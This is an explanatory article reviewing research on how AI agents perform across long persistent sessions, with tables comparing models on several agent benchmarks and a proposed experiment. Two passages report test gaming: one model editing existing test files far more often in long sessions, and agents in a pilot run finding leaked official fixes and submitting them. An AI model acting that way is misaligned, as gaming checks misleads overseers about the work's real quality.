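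Siu and colleagues scored each pair of tasks on whether the second would still be possible, and its grader still valid, after the first. They then searched for chains of compatible pairs and used a language model to reject any chain that could not plausibly be one person's working session. The final 347 chains use 189 of the 361 available tasks. Destructive tasks make up 9% of the unused tasks and 5% of the used ones, so even chains of ordinary tasks tend to favor work that does not disrupt the computer's state.

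In ChainWorld, the best of four agents completed 31% of the chains. The rate is low partly because a chain counts only if every task in it succeeds. An agent that solved each task 70% of the time would complete about 34% of three-task chains even if nothing carried over from earlier tasks hurt it. ChainWorld has no isolated runs of the same tasks for comparison, so its results don't show how many of the failures come from persistence.

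### Up to forty tasks in one session

Froger and colleagues at Meta ran every task both in a fresh session and as part of a long one, with the tasks and graders unchanged.

- GAIA2 tests personal assistants on a simulated smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. The agent works through 4 to 20 tasks in one session, for 255 tasks in all, and nothing resets between them. An email sent by mistake stays sent.
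- SWE-Bench Pro asks an agent to fix issues in real software projects. The agent works through up to 40 issues from one project in historical order, for 420 issues in 11 projects. Its conversation and its own files carry over, but before each issue the evaluator restores the project to the version that the issue belongs to.

Each agent attempted each GAIA2 task five times and each coding task three times in each kind of session. The table gives the average success rate and the share of tasks the agent solved in every run, both as percentages.

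| Benchmark | Model | Average, fresh | Average, long | Every run, fresh | Every run, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 Search | Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
| GAIA2 Search | GPT-5.4 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 76.2 | 81.2 |
| GAIA2 Search | DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.3 | 76.0 | 58.8 | 42.5 |
| GAIA2 Execution | Opus 4.6 | 83.2 | 80.2 | 67.4 | 61.1 |
| GAIA2 Execution | GPT-5.4 | 70.9 | 68.2 | 47.4 | 33.7 |
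| GAIA2 Execution | DeepSeek v4 Pro | 70.1 | 63.8 | 38.9 | 30.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 4.6 | 51.0 | 50.2 | 44.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | 53.8 | 53.6 | 44.5 | 36.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSeek v4 Pro | 50.4 | 44.3 | 41.2 | 30.5 |

In fresh sessions, DeepSeek v4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 on coding and with GPT-5.4 on GAIA2 Execution. In long sessions, it fell about six points behind Opus 4.6 and four behind GPT-5.4 on those tests. It lost an average of 5.9 points over the three tests, compared with 1.7 for Opus 4.6 and 0.3 for GPT-5.4. The 95% intervals for the other two models' average changes include zero. DeepSeek's loss is clear on Search and coding, but on Execution its interval runs from about −14 to +1.

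Reliability fell in more rows than the average did. The share of tasks solved in every run dropped in eight of the nine. GPT-5.4's average on SWE-Bench Pro moved by only 0.2 points, but the share of issues it fixed in all three runs dropped by 7.6 points. The average can stay the same while this share falls if, for example, one task goes from three successes to two and another from one to two.

GPT-5.4's coding figures don't quite fit together, though. Froger and colleagues report that in long sessions it fixed 60.2% of the issues at least once. If it fixed 36.9% every time, it fixed the other 23.3% at most twice in three tries, and its average could not exceed

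$$36.9 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 23.3 = 52.4$$

The reported average is 53.6. If the average and the 60.2% are right, the drop in reliability is at most 4.1 points.

### The script that stopped at 130 contacts

All three models produced 20% to 60% fewer output tokens per task in long sessions. On GAIA2 the reduction began with the second task, long before the conversation came near the model's input limit. Total cost may not fall by as much, because each request includes a longer conversation history.

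Some of this saving is a desirable effect of experience. On SWE-Bench Pro the models opened 24% to 32% fewer files because they had already worked on the project, and Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost almost no performance as a result. DeepSeek v4 Pro cut its output the most, committed early to broad changes, and edited existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 in fresh sessions.

On GAIA2, the agents wrote small Python scripts to process data and left them in their home directories. One script fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130 records, so it gives the right answer only if the person has no more than 130 contacts. Agents reused it in later tasks with that limit still in place. Opus 4.6 wrote a safer version that kept fetching until it had as many contacts as the app reported.

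In Froger and colleagues' comparison of 1,574 task runs in long sessions, runs whose scripts stopped at a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had everything. The comparison pools all models and tasks, so part of the gap may be that better models write more careful scripts. It also doesn't measure how much persistence hurts performance, because both groups worked in long sessions. But a test that deletes the agent's files after each task would never catch a mistake like this one carrying over to later tasks.

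In a pilot run, a worse habit spread the same way. A faulty set-up let agents read the projects' later history. Agents in long sessions found the official fixes there and were solving every issue by the third task. No agent did this in fresh sessions, because each reset erased what the agent had found.

### Why keeping more history made things worse

The agents' software summarised older conversation as it approached 200,000 tokens. This happened a median of seven times per project in GPT-5.4's coding sessions. Lost detail could explain the declines, so Froger and colleagues raised the limit to a million tokens, which kept nearly all the history.

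Every model did worse with the longer history. Compared with fresh sessions, GPT-5.4 lost 4.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.6 lost 7.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 15.1. Loss of detail therefore cannot be the main cause of the decline. Earlier studies had found that models become less accurate as their input grows, and effort also fell further with the longer history. Summaries seem to interrupt the fall in effort. In the two tasks after each summary, DeepSeek's output rose from 29% to 46% of its fresh-session level, though its success rate did not measurably recover.

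A very short limit caused the opposite problem. At 32,000 tokens on GAIA2, the models lost 2 to 12 points even in fresh sessions, because the software was summarising in the middle of tasks. At this limit, Opus 4.6 scored higher on Search in long sessions (88.4%) than in fresh ones (82.8%). Froger and colleagues conclude that long inputs, lossy summaries and adaptation to earlier work have competing effects, which they did not measure separately. Whether persistence helps a model can depend on a software setting, as Epoch AI also found with its board game.

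### Training inside a long session

Froger and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, by reinforcement learning in long sessions. They call the method Seq-RL.

1. The untrained model works through a chain of assistant tasks until its history exceeds about 100,000 tokens. It fails about three quarters of them, and the failures stay in the history.
2. The researchers freeze that state and have the model attempt the next six tasks from it, eight separate times.
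3. Each task earns a reward that also depends on how the later tasks go. With $r_i$ for the score on task $i$, the reward for every task except the last is

$$R_i = 0.85\, r_i + 0.15 \times \text{average of } r_{i+1}, \dots, r_6$$

The last term rewards an agent for leaving its files and notes in a useful state. Removing it lowered the final scores by two or three points, which is within the margin of error.

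None of this training involved programming, so SWE-Bench Pro tests whether the skill transfers. The table compares Seq-RL with ordinary training on single tasks and with two partial versions of it, all trained on the same 9,600 tasks.

| Training | Fresh session | Long session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the below | 45.8 | 25.6 | −20.2 |
| Single tasks | 46.3 | 24.4 | −21.9 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6 | 41.3 | −6.3 |
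| Six tasks in a row, no long history | 47.6 | 36.9 | −10.7 |
| Seq-RL | 48.0 | 42.0 | −6.0 |

The five versions score within 2.2 points of one another in fresh sessions, so a single-task benchmark would show little difference between them, but in long sessions their scores range from 24.4% to 42.0%. This is stronger evidence against judging persistent agents by single-task scores than anything in the comparison of the three larger models.

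Training with a long history accounts for most of the reduction in the gap from 21.9 points to 6.0. Training on single tasks that follow such a history works nearly as well as Seq-RL, and the six-task sequences mainly reduce output tokens, by 21% to 41% across the three tests. Seq-RL used about 25,000 GPU hours, compared with 15,000 for single-task training.

The model trained with Seq-RL also improved on MemoryArena, a purpose-built test in which later sessions depend on what the agent learned in earlier ones. Its success rate on the physics problems rose from 35% to 55%, whereas single-task training lowered it to 25%. Ordinary chains and purpose-built streams may therefore draw partly on the same ability, although this evidence comes from one model.

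### What stays artificial in an ordinary chain

The tasks in No Reset still arrive one at a time, each with its own instruction and grader. On SWE-Bench Pro, the evaluator also tells the agent when the project has changed, so that it does not assume its last fix is still in place. Working programmers get no such notice, and their fixes, good and bad, stay in the code.

GAIA2 preserves the agent's mistakes, but Froger and colleagues had to drop 65 of the 160 Execution tasks because they conflicted with others in the sequence. Real requests often conflict, as when somebody cancels a meeting booked the day before. The order of tasks is also fixed, and its effect is unknown.

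No task depends on the result of an earlier one, which limits how much memory can help. The results support Asawa and colleagues on this point. GPT-5.4, the only model that both groups tested, achieved about a fifth of its possible improvement on CL-Bench as a whole, but showed no measurable improvement in No Reset or on CL-Bench's sequence of ordinary bug reports. A chain of ordinary tasks is a weak test of how much an agent can learn, but it still separated DeepSeek v4 Pro from two models that had looked no better.

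### A faster start and the same finish

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, also from November 2026, falls between the two positions. Its agents get 30 minutes per task to build the best predictive model they can. The tasks are grouped into nine families of three to five, and those within a family deliberately share structure. In one family, five classification problems use the same data with different rules for the right answer. Other families use real records of electricity demand or road traffic. Each agent runs the tasks both with and without its history.

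The paper measures the final result and also how quickly good results arrive. If $B$ is the time allowed, the speed measure is

$$U = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B (\text{best score so far at time } t)\, dt$$

An agent that reaches a score of 80 after 5 of its 30 minutes and never improves further gets 80 × 25/30, or about 67. One that reaches 80 after 15 minutes gets 40, although both finish with the same result. The table shows the gains from keeping history, on a scale with a maximum score of 100.

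| Model | Final score without history | Gain in final score | Gain in speed measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |

With history, all five agents found good solutions sooner, but only Sonnet 4.6 finished clearly better. Agents with history led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through and by 1.2 points at the deadline. Most of the early lead came from submitting a first working solution sooner, as one might expect of agents that already have usable code. The smaller speed gains are uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol's gain varied by up to 7.1 points over three repeats and the other models ran only once.

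Another experiment tested whether the content of the memory mattered. Each agent started every task in a new session, with written notes from earlier tasks in the same family, notes from an unrelated family, or no notes. Relevant notes gave three of the four models a better first solution than irrelevant ones but slowed their search. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both kinds of notes raised the final score by about the same amount, so a gain over an agent without memory does not prove that the agent learned anything relevant. Evaluators of other memory systems could also use irrelevant notes as a control.

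No Reset and this study differ on what a stream should contain, but had similar results. Persistence mostly changed how much work the agents did and how soon they had something usable. Success rates changed little for the stronger models, so a benchmark that reports only final success would miss the main effect.

### The same tasks with more tools

Ordinary work also changes when somebody installs new software. In *EvoHarnessBench*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) keep the tasks the same and change the tools, written skills or specialist agents that a lead agent can call on. They start from two existing benchmarks, one of office software and one of mixed professional tasks called Agents' Last Exam, and work out which tools each task needs. They release the most widely needed tools first and then the rarer ones, over three to six stages. Each task joins the test at the first stage where everything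 it needs is available, and stays in it. The benchmark has 17 streams with 802 tasks.

In the main test, a new agent with no memory attempts the tasks at every stage. So if it does worse on an old task than an earlier agent did, the cause must be the larger set of tools or ordinary variation between runs.

On the office tasks, an agent using GPT-5 passed 26.0% when it saw only the tools each task required and 30.2% when it saw the whole catalogue, though it used nearly three times as many tokens with the whole catalogue. But success on older tasks fell as the set of tools, skills or specialist agents grew. The largest falls were 5.3% for tools, 4.0% for skills and 34.7% for specialist agents according to the paper's summary, but 12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4% according to its opening overview.

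Ke and colleagues use relative measures of transfer, and the lead agent in that test passed only 4.2% of the tasks with the full set of specialists, so a 34.7% fall would be about two percentage points. Their analysis of the office tasks suggests that when the agent failed a task it had once solved, this was usually because it had stopped calling specialists it needed, not because new ones distracted it.

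Memory did not reliably raise scores. The best memory method for tools raised the pass rate on office tasks from 30.2% to 38.6%, but on Agents' Last Exam it scored 10.1%, compared with 12.2% without memory. The main results all use GPT-5, and the skill results in particular may be out of date. GPT-5 used almost none of the written skills offered, while GPT-5.5 used 82% of them when it was shown only the relevant ones. The benchmark also never removes a tool, although companies often do.

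### What a buyer can learn from single-task scores

For a strong model at a 200,000-token limit, the average score on single tasks is a fair estimate of its average in a long session. The two averages stayed within about three points of each other on every test for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But the gap was six points for DeepSeek v4 Pro and 20 for Muse Glimmer-30B, and neither gap was predictable from the model's fresh-session scores. Single-task scores alone are therefore not enough to choose between two agents a few points apart.

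For jobs that nobody will check, the share of tasks solved in every run is more useful than the average success rate. The test should also give the agent the same input limit, software and tools that it will have in actual use, and the buyer should repeat the test after adding new tools.

A company can run its own version by giving the agent past jobs both ways, but a small test will catch only large problems. Froger and colleagues ran 420 coding tasks three times each to measure DeepSeek's loss to within 2.7 points. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, 20 jobs would give a margin of about 12 points, which is enough to detect a collapse like Muse Glimmer's but not a loss like DeepSeek's.

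### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Asawa et al. and Froger et al. could each be right about their own streams. To find out which kind of stream better predicts performance in real work, researchers would have to rank the same agents on both kinds and in real use.

In *SCLATE*, Jung, Salekin and colleagues at Apple (2026) come closest to testing whether results carry over to ordinary persistent work. They built software that runs unmodified agents on many benchmarks, and tested ten models with ten combinations of agent software and memory on a simulation of 30 workdays. They also tested smaller selections on four other benchmarks. Adding a separate memory system gave worse results than relying on the agent software's own memory in 11 of 50 comparisons.

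Rankings also changed from one benchmark to another. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and each program's own memory, Hermes beat Claude Code on the simulated workdays, 74.0% to 64.2%. On LongMemEval, which asks about facts from earlier conversations, Claude Code won 91% to 51%, because Hermes's memory is small and rejects new facts once it is full.

Jung and colleagues have no ranking from real use, which would show whether test results carry over to ordinary persistent work. A full experiment could go as follows.

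1. Choose about ten agents and run each with and without its history on a purpose-built stream and on a chain of ordinary tasks, in several orders.
2. Give the same agents real jobs for several weeks. Choose at random which projects let the agent keep its history, and record how often people accept the work and how long they spend correcting it. The random choice has to cover whole projects, because history passes from one job to the next.
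3. Rank the agents by how much history helped them in each of the three settings, and see which benchmark's ranking is closer to the one from real use.

The experiment would need more agents than the three frontier models in No Reset, because two unrelated rankings of three agents match exactly one time in six. With five agents the chance is one in 120, though close scores would still make the order uncertain. The answer may also depend on the type of work. CL-Bench's ranking might hold for an agent that spends months with one company's database, while a chain of ordinary tasks might better predict results for one that handles a queue of unrelated requests. The experiment should therefore include both kinds of work.
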